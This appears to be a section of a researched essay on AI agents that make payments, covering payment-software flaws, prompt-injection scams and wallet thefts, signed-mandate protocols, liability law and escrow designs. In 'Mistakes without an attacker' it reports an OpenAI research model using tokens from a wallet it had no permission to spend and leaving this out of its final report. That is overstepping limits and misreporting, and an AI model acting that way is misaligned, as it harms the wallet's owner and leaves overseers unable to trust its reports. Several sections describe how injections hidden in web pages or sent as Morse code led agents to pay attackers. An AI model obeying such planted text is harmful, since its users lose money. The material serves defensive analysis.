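A flaw in the software that agents use to pay put much larger sums at risk. The security company V12 reported it to x402's developers in August 2026. According to the Russian news report *Отдали криптокошельки роботам?* (Antipov, 2026), the standard software accepted the first payment option a server offered, with no limit on the amount. A dishonest seller could have asked for everything the wallet held in a given token, and an agent that signed automatically might have paid without the seller having to fool the language model.

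The developers fixed the flaw within about a week and limited each payment to $1. They did not announce the change as a security fix, so some users may not have known they needed to update. Antipov knew of no confirmed attacks on real wallets.

### Persuading agents to pay

Criminals have begun aiming prompt injections at agents that can pay. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a website posing as software documentation. Text hidden from human readers told agents to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error. Zscaler, a security company, tried the page on its own agent, which had no spending limit, using 26 language models. The agent paid when running on four of them: two of Meta's Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

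It isn't clear that any real agent fell for the scam. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but none for the small amount the website requested, according to SC Media. Zscaler's Amit Banker suspected that the attacker had kept the price low to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits.

The website also accepted credit cards. An attacker who cared mainly about making payments irreversible would presumably have asked only for cryptocurrency. This attacker may have expected hardly anyone to dispute a $3 charge, which would make card payments nearly as safe for him.

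Users can make such attacks easier by giving their agents a lot of freedom. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026) studied attacks that lead shopping agents into unwanted purchases. The attacks were more likely to succeed when the agent was allowed to complete a purchase with the account's default details or was told that the task was urgent. An ordinary user might give either instruction to save time.

How easily an agent is cheated also depends on its model. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) gave 12 models small budgets to buy data from simulated sellers, some of them dishonest. Nine models fell for a trick at least once, but GPT-6 Astra fell for none in 127 encounters. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests to pay again for data it had already bought, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 agreed to all nine. Across the 12 models, agents paid twice in 52 of 108 such cases.

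The sums were tiny. In one task, Sonnet 5.5 paid a seller another $0.001 for a company filing it had already paid for, while Opus 5.5 refused and bought the filing elsewhere for $0.010. A seller would have to cheat thousands of agents this way to make a few dollars. Chen and colleagues ran each task only once per model, and their company sells access to models.

*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a public competition with $6,500 in prizes, in which people tried to talk a simulated bank's AI agent into breaking its payment rules. Uchibeke then replayed 4,371 of these attempts against 14 models. When the rules allowed payments only to approved recipients, the models made a forbidden transfer in 140 of 76,842 trials, or about one in 550.

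Uchibeke also repeated the trials with a fixed check between the model and the payment tool. The check blocked any payment that broke the rules, and there were no forbidden transfers in 69,297 trials. Uchibeke's company makes the check, but the result is plausible because comparing a recipient with a list doesn't require judging whether somebody is lying.

These results weaken the premise that outsiders can influence an agent's actions, at least when a strong model makes payments subject to a fixed check. Still, one forbidden transfer in 550 is a lot if an attacker can keep trying for free. An attacker who adapts messages to the model's replies, instead of replaying them, might also do better.

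In July, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that four research teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days. By August, criminals were developing their own injection tools, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026).

### Thefts from agents' wallets

In March 2025, AIXBT, an agent that commented on cryptocurrency markets, lost 55 ether, worth about $100,000. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) reports that an intruder got into the agent's control dashboard and used malicious prompts to reach its wallet. The more basic failure was in access control, because the intruder should not have been able to use the dashboard. E-gold's phishers similarly got into customers' accounts with stolen passphrases.

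The May 2026 theft from a wallet linked to xAI's chatbot Grok depended more on manipulating the model. Bankr, a service whose bot moves cryptocurrency on command, had automatically created the wallet for Grok's account on X. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, the attacker first gave the wallet a digital collectible that unlocked its transfer tools, then used a Morse code message to get Grok and Bankr's bot to send 3 billion tokens. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) put the tokens' value at $150,000 to $200,000.

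Permissions also failed here, because an outsider could widen them by sending a gift. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* points out that a model may do ordinary work while the software around it gives its output too much authority. For example, decoding Morse code is harmless unless another program treats the result as an order to pay.

The transfer was final on the blockchain, yet Bankr said about 80% of the funds came back. The news site AMBCrypto reported estimates of 80% to 88% and said the return followed public pressure, though it could not fully confirm the details. This recovery rate is within the range Anderson gave for phished funds at banks. If the attacker kept the other 20% of the $150,000, he still made about $30,000.

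A thief who had attracted less attention might have kept everything. Both agents were well known and held cryptocurrency, so their cases are poor evidence about agents that shop for ordinary people. The cases also don't show that irreversibility attracted the thieves, who may have chosen these wallets because they were easy to control.

### What the attacker gains

The premise that the attacker gains from the action is the weakest, because many irreversible actions are worth nothing to him.

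| Action | How an attacker might profit | What would reduce his profit |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | He keeps the money | Recovering the money |
| Disclosure | He sells or uses the information | Making the information useless, for example by changing a password |
| Granting access | He copies data or makes payments | Withdrawing access before he uses it |
| Publication | He reaches people with an advertisement or scam | Removing the post before many people see it |
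| Deletion | He demands a ransom, or a rival pays him | Restoring the data from a backup |

A payment gives the thief money immediately, so recovering it takes away exactly what he wanted. Information is only worth stealing if someone can use it. Stolen profiles sell because buyers can use them to impersonate people. The disclosure of a private letter may be just as irreversible, but there may be nobody who would pay for the letter.

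Giving an attacker access to an account may be the most useful of these actions to the attacker, even though it is one of the easiest to undo. The owner can withdraw access in seconds, but the attacker may already have copied files or made payments by then. An agent that asked for approval only before irreversible actions might therefore grant access without asking.

Deletion usually makes money for an attacker only through extortion or sabotage. A criminal can sell deleted files back to their owner only if he has kept a copy, and then the deletion isn't truly irreversible. A rival of the owner might pay an attacker to destroy a database, but the attacker would have to find that rival and a way into that particular database.

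Publication creates a similar problem for a blackmailer, who can't demand money to keep a letter private once an agent has published it. Publication is more useful to someone who wants an audience, such as a scammer who gets a trusted person's agent to post a link. Deleting the post doesn't recover money that readers have already sent the scammer.

The instructions people hide in web pages are also evidence about what they want. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, found 15,387 prompt injections on 11,722 web pages. They classified them by purpose, sometimes giving one injection more than one label:

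- 8,894 tried to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense.
- 4,093 tried to stop AI systems from reusing personal information or copyrighted work.
- 3,096 tried to reveal whether a visitor was an AI.
- 1,521 tried to improve the reputation of a product, source or person.
- 13 tried to extract secrets or a system's own instructions.

The largest group included 157 injections that tried to make an AI system run commands, such as deleting a database. The classification had no category for payments.

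Few of these people seem to have been trying to make an agent do something irreversible. Those with a commercial motive more often wanted a favourable review or a prominent mention, which can be profitable even if everything the agent does can be reversed.

Google's researchers also found hidden instructions to delete a user's files. According to Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, they thought this simple attack was unlikely to work and that most of the website authors they found were running experiments or playing pranks. But they also found that malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

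Some attackers do want money. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint found instructions for a complete PayPal transaction. PayPal is near the soft end of the May scale, so this attacker, like the one who accepted credit cards, was apparently willing to risk a reversal.

These web searches miss a good deal because both studies used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. As Google notes, the archive leaves out most social media, so it would not have shown the message that led to the Grok theft. It also excludes private email, which an attacker might prefer when targeting a particular victim.

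Irreversibility can therefore increase the harm to the victim without making the attack more attractive. Suppose an outsider gets an agent to delete a database that would cost $50,000 to rebuild. A backup that reduces the cost to $500 saves the company $49,500, but takes nothing from an attacker who had no way to profit from the deletion. If the agent had instead sent the attacker $50,000, recovering $49,500 of it would have returned that money to the company and taken it from the attacker.

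Vandals are an exception, because they may want to cause as much damage as possible. A backup might make a database less appealing to them even though they never expected to make money from attacking it.

### Before anyone notices

An x402 payment takes seconds, and an agent can make one while its user is asleep. AIXBT's operators paused its dashboard only after the ether was gone. People may overlook small payments, so an attacker who takes $3 from each victim may not need to be quick.

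Software can also check a payment before it goes through, as fast as an agent can make it. The check Uchibeke tested worked without anyone having to recognise an attack. Chen and colleagues recommend that agents compare each request with their receipts and the seller's listed price before paying. Repeat charges and inflated prices accounted for 112 of the 141 successful tricks in their tests, so these two checks could have prevented most of them.

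Some defences give people more time to notice an attack. A bank can delay a suspicious payment, or a third party can hold the money in escrow until the buyer has received the goods. Whether an agent's payment becomes final before anyone notices therefore depends on how the payment system is designed, as well as on how quickly the agent acts.

### How agents differ from e-gold's customers

In October 2005, during the argument over whether e-gold's payments were really final, the cryptographer John Kelsey (2005) warned in *Financial Cryptography Update* that irreversible payments would cause serious problems when people made them on computers that were very hard to secure, and that one flaw in the software could let a criminal steal an enormous amount. His warning applies fairly well to AI agents.

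Kelsey added that an attacker who wanted to cause chaos wouldn't need to keep most of the money. The attacker could move it randomly between other people's accounts while making sure his own also gained. The victims would sue the payment company, the only party they could reach, and it would go broke.

Many agents run on the same model or use the same payment software, so a single flaw could affect them all. An e-gold phisher could send the same email to thousands of people, but had to fool each of them individually. An agent with the flawed x402 software might have paid any dishonest seller it dealt with. Ling and colleagues also found flaws in the protocol itself, which affect every program that follows it, but these mainly help dishonest buyers.

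Attacks on language models don't necessarily work so widely. In Uchibeke's trials with approved recipients, only 73 of 2,809 attacks defeated any model, and one defeated five. But the manipulated seller listing worked about equally well on all three models that Li and colleagues tested. Even an attack that works on only one model could affect many people if that model is popular.

Spending limits can make agents much less profitable to rob than e-gold accounts. A phisher with an e-gold passphrase could take the whole balance. If an agent has access to $1,000 but can spend only $50, a thief can take at most $50, even if every payment is final. For the thief, this is the same as stealing all $1,000 and having 95% of it recovered.

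A limit on each payment is weaker than a limit on the total. Under x402's new default, a seller who cheated 100,000 agents once each could still make up to $100,000. He could make more by charging them repeatedly, because each agent's developers have to set its overall budget separately.

The company that runs an agent may also be able to monitor it. E-gold could see payments between accounts but not what happened on its customers' computers. An AI company might see both the instruction an agent received and the payment that followed, and notice the same unusual pattern across thousands of users. People who run agents on their own computers may have nobody doing this monitoring.

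Monitoring makes an attack less valuable if defenders can block the method after a few uses. But it doesn't recover payments that are already final. An attacker who expects a quick response also has a reason to target as many agents as possible at once.

### Mistakes without an attacker

Agents can also make unauthorised payments when nobody is attacking them. On June 26, 2026, an OpenAI research model was updating a cryptocurrency trading app and needed tokens to pay fees on a test network, but it had no permission to spend any. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the model checked 362 wallet addresses linked to publicly available recovery phrases, which work like passwords. It found a wallet with enough tokens and used them to pay the fees.

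According to its logs, the model considered whether it was allowed to use the wallet and decided that this was acceptable because the phrase was public and the tokens had no cash value. It left the spending out of its final report, and OpenAI discovered the spending three months later, in an audit on September 25.

No outsider had tricked the model or stood to gain from the payment, so this case isn't evidence that irreversibility attracts attackers. A way to reverse the payment could have helped the wallet's owner, but only if it had remained available for at least three months.

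An outsider can profit from an agent's mistake without having planned it. In February 2026, someone on social media asked the trading bot Lobstar Wilde for a small donation, and the bot sent its entire holding of a cryptocurrency. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) values the transfer at $441,000. Live Bitcoin News' *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet* gives $250,000 for what appears to be the same incident and attributes the transfer to a coding error.

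The person who asked for the donation may not have expected nearly that much. But others who hear about such a mistake have a reason to send similar requests to other bots, especially if they expect to keep what they receive.

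## Signed authority and who bears the loss

A fixed check can stop an agent from breaking its user's rules only if whoever runs the check can find out what the rules are. A shop that receives an order from a stranger's agent usually can't find this out. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to deal with this problem. Under AP2, the user approves a mandate, a signed record of what the agent may buy and within what limits. The agent then presents the mandate to the companies that handle the purchase.

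The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* promises "deterministic, non-repudiable proof of intent". Lawyers objected to similar claims about digital signatures in 2000, and the protocol's mandates have some of the same gaps. A mandate can show what limits the user set and whether a purchase stayed within them, but an agent can obey every limit and still buy from a criminal.

### What the mandates contain

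A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent buys, and a Payment Mandate covers how it pays. Either can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits for a purchase the agent hasn't found yet, and a closed mandate approves one particular purchase.

| Mandate | Main contents | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Open Checkout | Acceptable products, quantities and merchants | The merchant |
| Closed Checkout | The merchant's signed list of goods and prices | The merchant |
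| Open Payment | Limits such as a maximum amount, approved payees, a total budget or a range of dates | The user's wallet provider, the card network and the merchant's payment processor |
| Closed Payment | The exact amount, payee and payment method | The same companies |

Both closed mandates include a digital fingerprint of the merchant's signed cart, so a thief can't take the approval for one purchase and attach it to another.

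If the user is present, the agent fills a cart and the merchant signs it, which commits the merchant to the price. Ordinary software, with no language model involved, then shows the user the purchase. The user approves it, for example with a fingerprint, and the software signs the two closed mandates. The wallet provider checks the Payment Mandate and releases a payment token, and the merchant checks the Checkout Mandate and takes the payment. Signed receipts go back to the agent.

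To let the agent buy something later, the user approves two open mandates before leaving, both of which name the agent's verification key. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it signs the closed mandates with its signature key and sends them with the open ones, so the companies can compare the purchase with the limits. If a company can't confirm that the purchase fits, it can ask for the user to come back and approve it.

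In the documentation's sample, the agent may spend up to $200 on one model of gold sneaker from one named shop, and the mandates expire an hour after the user approves them. The agent finds the shoes for $199.

The user's approval may not be signed with the user's own key. AP2 allows the company that provides the agent to sign with its own key after getting the user's consent, and the sample open mandates appear to use such a key. The signature then proves that the company recorded an approval. In a dispute between the user and that company, this is weaker evidence than a signature only the user could have made.

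AP2's *Core Concepts* page describes the earlier version, in which users signed a Cart Mandate when they were present and an Intent Mandate when they were not. A separate Payment Mandate showed the card network that an agent was involved. Version 0.2, which Google released in April 2026, replaced the Cart and Intent Mandates with closed and open Checkout Mandates and gave Payment Mandates their own limits.

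The old Intent Mandate included the agent's understanding of the request in ordinary language. The new mandates rely on limits that simple software can test, which makes the checks more dependable. The specification doesn't require a summary of the agent's understanding, so there may be less evidence of what the user asked for.

When Google released the new version of AP2, it donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that sets open standards (*We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). A FIDO working group is now developing specifications from AP2 and from Verifiable Intent, a format Mastercard developed with Google for evidence of what users approved. Nishant Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, writes that people handling disputes will still need to know what the user authorised and whether the transaction stayed within those bounds.

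### Headphones for $190

Suppose a user wants headphones for under $200 and leaves her agent to buy them. AP2 has no standard way to limit a purchase to a type of product, so her open Checkout Mandate lists several acceptable models. Her open Payment Mandate sets a maximum of $200 but doesn't restrict who can receive the money.

While comparing prices, the agent reads a page with hidden text that directs it to a criminal's shop. The shop offers one of the approved models for $190 and signs a cart with that model and price. The agent signs the closed mandates, and the wallet provider confirms that $190 is less than $200. The payment goes through, but the headphones never arrive.

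Every signature is valid. The record shows that somebody approved the limits on the user's behalf, that the agent's key was used to approve this purchase, and that the shop promised a particular model for $190. It can't show whether the shop ever had any headphones, or why the agent chose that shop, because the mandates don't include the pages the agent read.

The item check also did not prevent the theft, because AP2 makes the merchant responsible for it, and the merchant was the thief. Even an honest check might have failed, because the mandate identifies products by codes, and a criminal can copy a genuine product's code into his own cart.

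AP2's specification assumes that preventing prompt injection is infeasible and relies on the limits to cap the damage. The limits did so in this case, since the criminal could not have charged $1,900. But a lower limit would not have stopped the fraud, because with a maximum of $180 he could have asked for $179.

If the user's Payment Mandate had limited approved payees to three shops she knew, the wallet provider would have refused to release the token and she would have lost nothing. Listing the shops only in the Checkout Mandate would not have been enough, because the criminal would again have been responsible for the check.

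Under AP2, however, the agent drafts the mandates that the user approves. If it has already read the hidden text, it might put the criminal's shop on the list, and the user would have to notice the addition. A payee list may also fail if the criminal sells through a marketplace that the user has approved. Even when the list works, the agent can't take a genuine offer of $150 from a shop that isn't on it.

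Asking the user to approve the final purchase gives her a chance to notice an unfamiliar shop. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, works this way. Chargeflow, a company that sells tools for handling payment disputes, reports in *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026) that users approve each payment with a check such as Face ID, and that OpenAI plans to add spending limits and pre-approved purchases. A user who approves a payment to a convincing fake shop can still lose her money, just as she could if she had found the shop herself.

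### Who pays in the United States

AP2 supplies evidence for disputes but doesn't determine who bears the loss. In the United States, that depends partly on how the agent paid.

Regulation E, which covers debit cards and most electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, makes the bank bear most of the loss from unauthorised transfers. CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* defines a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit. But if the consumer gives a relative her card, the relative's transfers generally count as authorised, even those that exceed her instructions.

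Goodwin applies this to agents too, and considers the position between the user and the bank largely settled. A prompt injection makes that position less clear, because an outsider caused the payment. The bank could argue that the headphones buyer gave her agent access and the agent fell for a fake shop, as a relative might have done. She could reply that the criminal initiated the payment by taking control of her agent.

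CFPB guidance gives the user some support. If a fraudster hacks into a consumer's phone and uses her mobile wallet to make a transfer, the transfer is unauthorised, even though she willingly gave the wallet her card details. But that hacker operates the wallet himself. The headphones seller persuaded an agent to make a purchase that the user had allowed, so the bank seems to have the better argument. The user would have a stronger case if hidden text had made the agent send her savings to a stranger.

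The regulation also defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and an AI agent is neither. The person who initiated the transfer could therefore be the user, the agent's provider, or the attacker. In November 2026, Chargeflow found no guidance from the regulator on how the rule applies to AI agents. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents American retail banks, also sees potential gaps in the law but hasn't called for immediate new regulation.

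A credit card would probably give the headphones buyer an easier remedy. Regulation Z, the equivalent rule for credit cards, treats a payment as authorised if whoever made it had even apparent authority, which arguably includes an agent that has exceeded its instructions. But it lets customers dispute goods that the seller didn't deliver as agreed, so she would not need to prove that the payment was unauthorised. The cart the shop signed would help her show what the shop had promised. Goodwin notes that the merchant bears the loss in practice. If the merchant has disappeared, its payment processor may have to bear it.

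According to Chargeflow, the October 24, 2026 edition of Visa's rules adds a rule that makes cardholders responsible for any actions of the companies that provide their payment agents. This is close to e-gold's old term about passwords, but it is less severe in practice because Visa's existing dispute procedures still apply and, under CFPB guidance, private network rules can't reduce a consumer's rights under Regulation E. A bank therefore can't cite Visa's rule to refuse a refund for a debit card payment that the law treats as unauthorised.

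Businesses have less protection. In American states, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code governs their payment orders, as well as wire transfers. If a bank and its customer agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, an order generally binds the customer even if it was unauthorised. If the agreed procedure were signed mandates, a valid signature could be enough to make the customer bear the loss. That would be close to the literal non-repudiation that lawyers criticised in 2000.

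Goodwin thinks the greater uncertainty is over whether the user or the agent's provider bears the loss. In its example, an agent books a connecting flight that meets all the traveller's stated conditions but leaves her only an hour to clear customs and recheck her bags. She might argue that a usable ticket was an obvious condition. The statutes don't settle this, so a court would have to consider what she told the agent, how it interpreted her instructions and what records exist.

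### Mistakes in automated transactions

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every American state has adopted, recognises contracts made by software even if no human reviewed them. Section 10 lets individuals undo some mistakes. Suppose a shopper types 11 instead of 1 when ordering headphones from an automated shop, and the shop gives her no chance to correct the number. She can cancel the order if she promptly reports the mistake, takes reasonable steps to return what she received, and hasn't benefited from it.

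This provision fits the fraudulent headphone sale poorly. It covers an error by an individual dealing with another party's automated system, but here the buyer's own agent chose the shop. A court might treat the agent's choice as hers, but it would then have to decide whether being deceived by hidden text counts as an error under the section.

The Act may not help much with mistakes in a mandate either. If she typed $2,000 instead of $200, the approval screen would have given her a chance to correct the limit. The Act leaves other errors to the parties' contract and the law of mistake. She could also sue the seller for fraud, if she could find him.

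### Britain and the European Union

Under the EU's 2015 payment services directive and the British regulations of 2017 that implemented it, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it. The provider generally has to refund unauthorised payments unless the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. A record that somebody used the customer's card or login is not necessarily enough to prove consent. By the same reasoning, a valid mandate should be evidence of consent but not conclusive proof.

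But the headphones buyer did approve a set of limits, and it isn't clear whether that means consenting to every payment within them. In Pinsent Masons' *‘High’ priority to establish agentic payment protocols, says UK Treasury* (2026), the lawyer Malcolm Dowden points out that whether the agent exceeded its authority has to be settled before anyone can decide who is liable.

Britain's refund rule for authorised push payment scams could help if the agent paid by bank transfer. But that rule protects customers whom a criminal has tricked into paying, and here the criminal tricked the agent. A bank might argue that the payment was authorised, because it was within the mandate, and that nobody deceived the customer. If both arguments succeeded, she could lose both the protection for unauthorised payments and the protection for scams.

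In July 2026 the Treasury acknowledged that Britain's rules "may not fully facilitate the use of agentic AI". It opened a consultation and, according to the law firm Linklaters, asked how standards for consent and authentication, and liability for unauthorised payments, should change. The consultation closed in October, and by mid-November the Treasury had not published a response.

Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, raised a more basic problem in a speech in July. A human agent who goes beyond his instructions can become responsible for what he does. An AI agent has no legal personality, so Bailey asked whether the user must be responsible at all times. If so, he said, users may need to constrain their agents in ways that work against the direction of AI development.

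The European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act on November 11, 2026. It is not yet law, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes, and the European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions. Chargeflow describes Article 26, which would let consumers choose whether an agent must ask them to confirm every contract, only some contracts, or none. Consumers would keep their legal rights whichever option they chose. A provider with a financial interest in a contract would also have to disclose that interest and obtain confirmation.

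The proposal still wouldn't settle who bears the loss on the headphones. Article 26 excludes financial services and leaves the validity of contracts to national law. The duty to disclose conflicts of interest wouldn't expose the criminal, because the criminal had no arrangement with the agent's provider.

### When the record is against an honest customer

Merchants have good reason to want signed mandates. In *Agent Payments Protocol*, PayPal's announcement of its support for AP2, Mehrotra (2025) expects them to help merchants answer disputes and to protect consumers from unauthorised agent activity. A customer who approved a particular pair of shoes from a particular shop will find it hard to claim later that she knew nothing about them, so someone who merely regrets a purchase may not bother to make a false claim.

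The record can also help the customer. If an agent spends $250 under a mandate for $200, she can use the record to prove the overspending. With only a spoken instruction, she might have no evidence.

The headphones buyer is in a worse position. Her mandates look the same as those of a customer who received genuine headphones and is lying about it. A bank employee with many claims to assess may be tempted to reject any claim with a valid mandate. The buyer also can't easily show what her agent read on a web page that the criminal has since changed.

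The more false claims that signed mandates deter, the less a bank should infer from a valid mandate when a customer disputes a purchase. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 disputes about purchases with valid mandates, and 900 of them are false. If it rejects them all, it is right 90% of the time but refuses all 100 honest victims. If signed evidence deters 800 of the false claims, 100 false and 100 honest claims remain, and rejecting them all is wrong half the time.

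American banks can't skip the investigation. The CFPB found in 2019 that one institution had acted unreasonably by summarily denying claims from customers who had bought from the same merchant before. The institution had ignored other relevant information, including what the customers said. Rejecting a claim solely because the mandate was valid might be unreasonable for the same reason.

A proper investigation would look beyond the mandate. For example, the agent's provider might have a copy of the hidden text, or the bank might find that 40 other customers had complained about the same new shop. The user has neither kind of information, which is a good reason not to make her prove the fraud.

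### Who has a reason to prevent the fraud

Liability also affects how much companies spend on prevention. Suppose an AI company's users would lose $3 million a year to fake shops, and the company could prevent all the losses by spending $1 million on checking sellers. The checks are worthwhile overall. But if the users bear the losses, the company saves nothing directly, though it may worry about its reputation. If it has to pay a quarter of the losses, the checks save it $750,000, which is less than they cost. Once its share is more than a third, it has a financial reason to pay for the checks.

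Users can also prevent some fraud by setting narrower mandates, and a guaranteed full refund gives them less reason to do so. But users can't inspect every page their agents read, and making them bear the whole loss would give the companies less reason to improve their defences. Visa's new rule could have this effect where the law doesn't override it, although Visa can disqualify agent providers, which gives them another reason to be careful.

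The loss can also fall on an honest merchant that had no way to prevent it. If hidden text on another website leads an agent to buy the wrong camera from an ordinary shop, the shop sees a normal order. Goodwin points out that large merchants may be able to shift such risks to the agent's provider by contract, while small ones usually lack the bargaining power. The provider would then have more reason to prevent attacks on purchases from large merchants than on purchases from small ones.

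Payment processors can investigate merchants before accepting them as customers, and a processor has a reason to do this well if it must cover refunds when a fraudulent merchant disappears. Britain similarly splits the cost of refunding victims of push payment scams between the sending and receiving banks. The British rule probably reduced some kinds of fraud, which suggests that such incentives can work.

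Signed mandates could strengthen these incentives even if the user always gets a refund. The companies could use the mandates to find out whether the agent had exceeded a limit, the wallet provider had failed to check one, or the merchant had broken its promise, and then charge the loss to the company at fault.

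## Making agents' payments recoverable, and what that costs

If the agent's provider refunds $190 to the woman who never received her headphones, the criminal still has the money she paid. To take it from him, somebody has to stop the payment before he can use the money, or find the money before he spends it.

A payment system can delay a payment, hold the money until the goods arrive, or trace and freeze it afterwards. Most of these methods work only if somebody notices the theft in time, and people use agents partly so that they don't have to watch every purchase.

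### How long a recall window needs to be

A simple model shows how much the delay in noticing matters:

share recovered = q × (1 − e^(−W/τ))

W is the window, or the time during which the victim can recall the payment. The average time a victim takes to notice the theft is τ, and q is the chance that a recall works if the victim asks in time. The model assumes that a victim who hasn't noticed yet is equally likely to notice in any given hour. Here are the results if every timely recall works (q = 1):

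| Average time to notice | 24-hour window | 72-hour window | 30-day window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 63% | 95% | 100% |
| 7 days | 13% | 35% | 99% |
| 30 days | 3% | 10% | 63% |

In the earlier example, a thief who needed no mule broke even when victims recovered 75% of the money. If victims notice the theft after a day on average, a recall window of about 33 hours is enough to reach that rate. If they take a week on average, the window has to be nearly ten days. If fewer than 75% of recalls succeed, no window is long enough.

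Software could help by alerting the user whenever an agent pays somebody new. Alerts for every one-cent purchase would probably be useless, because the user would soon stop reading them.

The model also treats q as fixed, which is reasonable when the money is held where the thief can't touch it. But if he can spend it immediately, the chance of getting it back falls quickly, and a right to complain for 80 days is worth much less than an 80-day hold.

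### Delays and vaults

Since October 2024, the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 have let British banks delay an outgoing payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. The bank can use the time to ask the customer whether she meant to pay. When an agent ordered the payment, the question may help more than the delay, since she may not have known about it until the bank called. The question won't help much if the criminal has fooled her as well as the agent.

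On Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system, the recipient's bank can also hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours after it arrives, according to Banco Central do Brasil's *Guia de implementação dos procedimentos de devolução no Pix*, a guide for banks. During the hold, the recipient can't spend the money but can send all of it back, so that an honest payer in a hurry can pay some other way. Because banks have very little time to assess each payment as it arrives, the guide recommends that they check their customers' fraud records in advance and automatically hold payments to customers with many fraud markers.

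A time-locked vault delays payments without involving a bank. *ERC-20R and ERC-721R* (Wang, Wang and Boneh, 2022) mentions a Bitcoin design in which the owner has at least two keys and withdrawals take 24 hours to become final. Suppose a user keeps $5,000 in such a vault. She gives her agent the key that starts withdrawals and keeps the cancellation key offline. If a web page tricks the agent into withdrawing everything, she has a day to cancel, and she doesn't have to convince anyone that a theft took place. If she notices after 25 hours, she has lost the money. She also can't use the vault to pay a shop that wants the money immediately, so she would need a second, smaller wallet for ordinary purchases.

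Reversecoin, a cryptocurrency launched in 2015, had an offline key that could either cancel a payment or confirm it immediately. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker could steal this key or trick the owner into using it. Giving an agent access to the key would make the trick easier, because an attacker could use a prompt injection to make the agent both send the payment and confirm it.

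### Escrow until delivery

On a blockchain, the third party that holds money in escrow can be a smart contract, a program that releases the money only under fixed rules.

x402's ordinary payments go directly to the seller, with no built-in way to return them. In May 2026 the protocol's developers accepted a specification for refundable payments, called authCapture, which A1igator (2026), in *Add authCapture scheme specification*, had submitted for the refund project x402r. By default, as its overview page *Scheme* explains, a purchase works like this:

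1. The buyer's agent signs an authorisation for a maximum amount.
2. A facilitator submits the authorisation, which locks the money in escrow.
3. The seller delivers.
4. A "capture authoriser", which may be a company or another smart contract, either releases the money to the seller or returns it to the buyer.
5. If the capture authoriser does neither by a deadline, the buyer can take the money back.

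If the headphones buyer's agent had paid through escrow, and the capture authoriser had required proof of delivery, the criminal would have received nothing. But in x402 the seller lists the payment methods it accepts, and a criminal would presumably list only direct payment. Escrow therefore protects the buyer only if her wallet blocks direct payments to unfamiliar sellers, at least above some small amount.

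Some agents already use escrow. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes x402 payments on the Agent Commerce Protocol, through which agents sell services. The buyer's money goes into a shared escrow contract, which later pays the seller, minus fees for the platform and an evaluator. Since every job uses the same contract, a flaw in it might put all the buyers' money at risk. Coinbase's developer instructions, *Authorization*, also describe holds on x402 payments, but a setting completes the payment automatically as soon as the hold succeeds, which leaves no time to check the delivery.

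Escrow is harder to arrange when the seller has deadlines of its own. Suppose an airline reserves a seat until 6 p.m., when the buyer can also reclaim her money from escrow. The airline issues the ticket at 5:59, but the blockchain takes a few minutes to record the airline's claim to the money. At 6:01 the buyer takes the money back and keeps the ticket.

Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad (2026), in *Agentic Settlement Protocol*, solve this by setting an earlier deadline for issuing the ticket. The gap between the two deadlines must cover the time to send the claim, get it into a block and make it final, plus any difference between clocks. If these add up to ten minutes, the airline must issue the ticket by 5:50. The escrow contract rejects claims for tickets issued later. The protocol is still a design, with no measurements yet from a working version.

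The contract also needs confirmation that the seller has delivered. In this design, the company operating the system signs a receipt recording that the seller's computers reported the delivery. Mohammadkhani and colleagues acknowledge that the receipt doesn't prove the seller delivered anything. For example, a criminal who mails an empty box might get a genuine tracking number for it.

Escrow also doesn't help when the agent, rather than the seller, makes the mistake. *RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026) gives the example of an AI travel agent that books nonrefundable flights for the wrong week. The airline has provided what the agent ordered, so the escrow contract would pay the airline. The paper proposes keeping a settlement provisional until independent checks have compared the result with what the user asked for and any appeal period has ended. Any significant payment would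 require evidence that meets a grade the parties had agreed in advance, though even strong evidence can mislead. If the checks find that the agent chose the wrong week, somebody other than the airline may have to pay for the flights.

### Chargebacks and reserves

A chargeback reverses a payment that the merchant has already received. The customer complains to her bank, which takes the money back from the merchant's bank, and that bank takes it from the merchant. The merchant can contest the claim, for example with a delivery record. American direct debits have a similar procedure, and Oliver saw evidence that banks became far more careful about which businesses they accepted after they had to cover a loss.

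If the merchant has already emptied his account and disappeared, his bank pays instead and the thief loses nothing.

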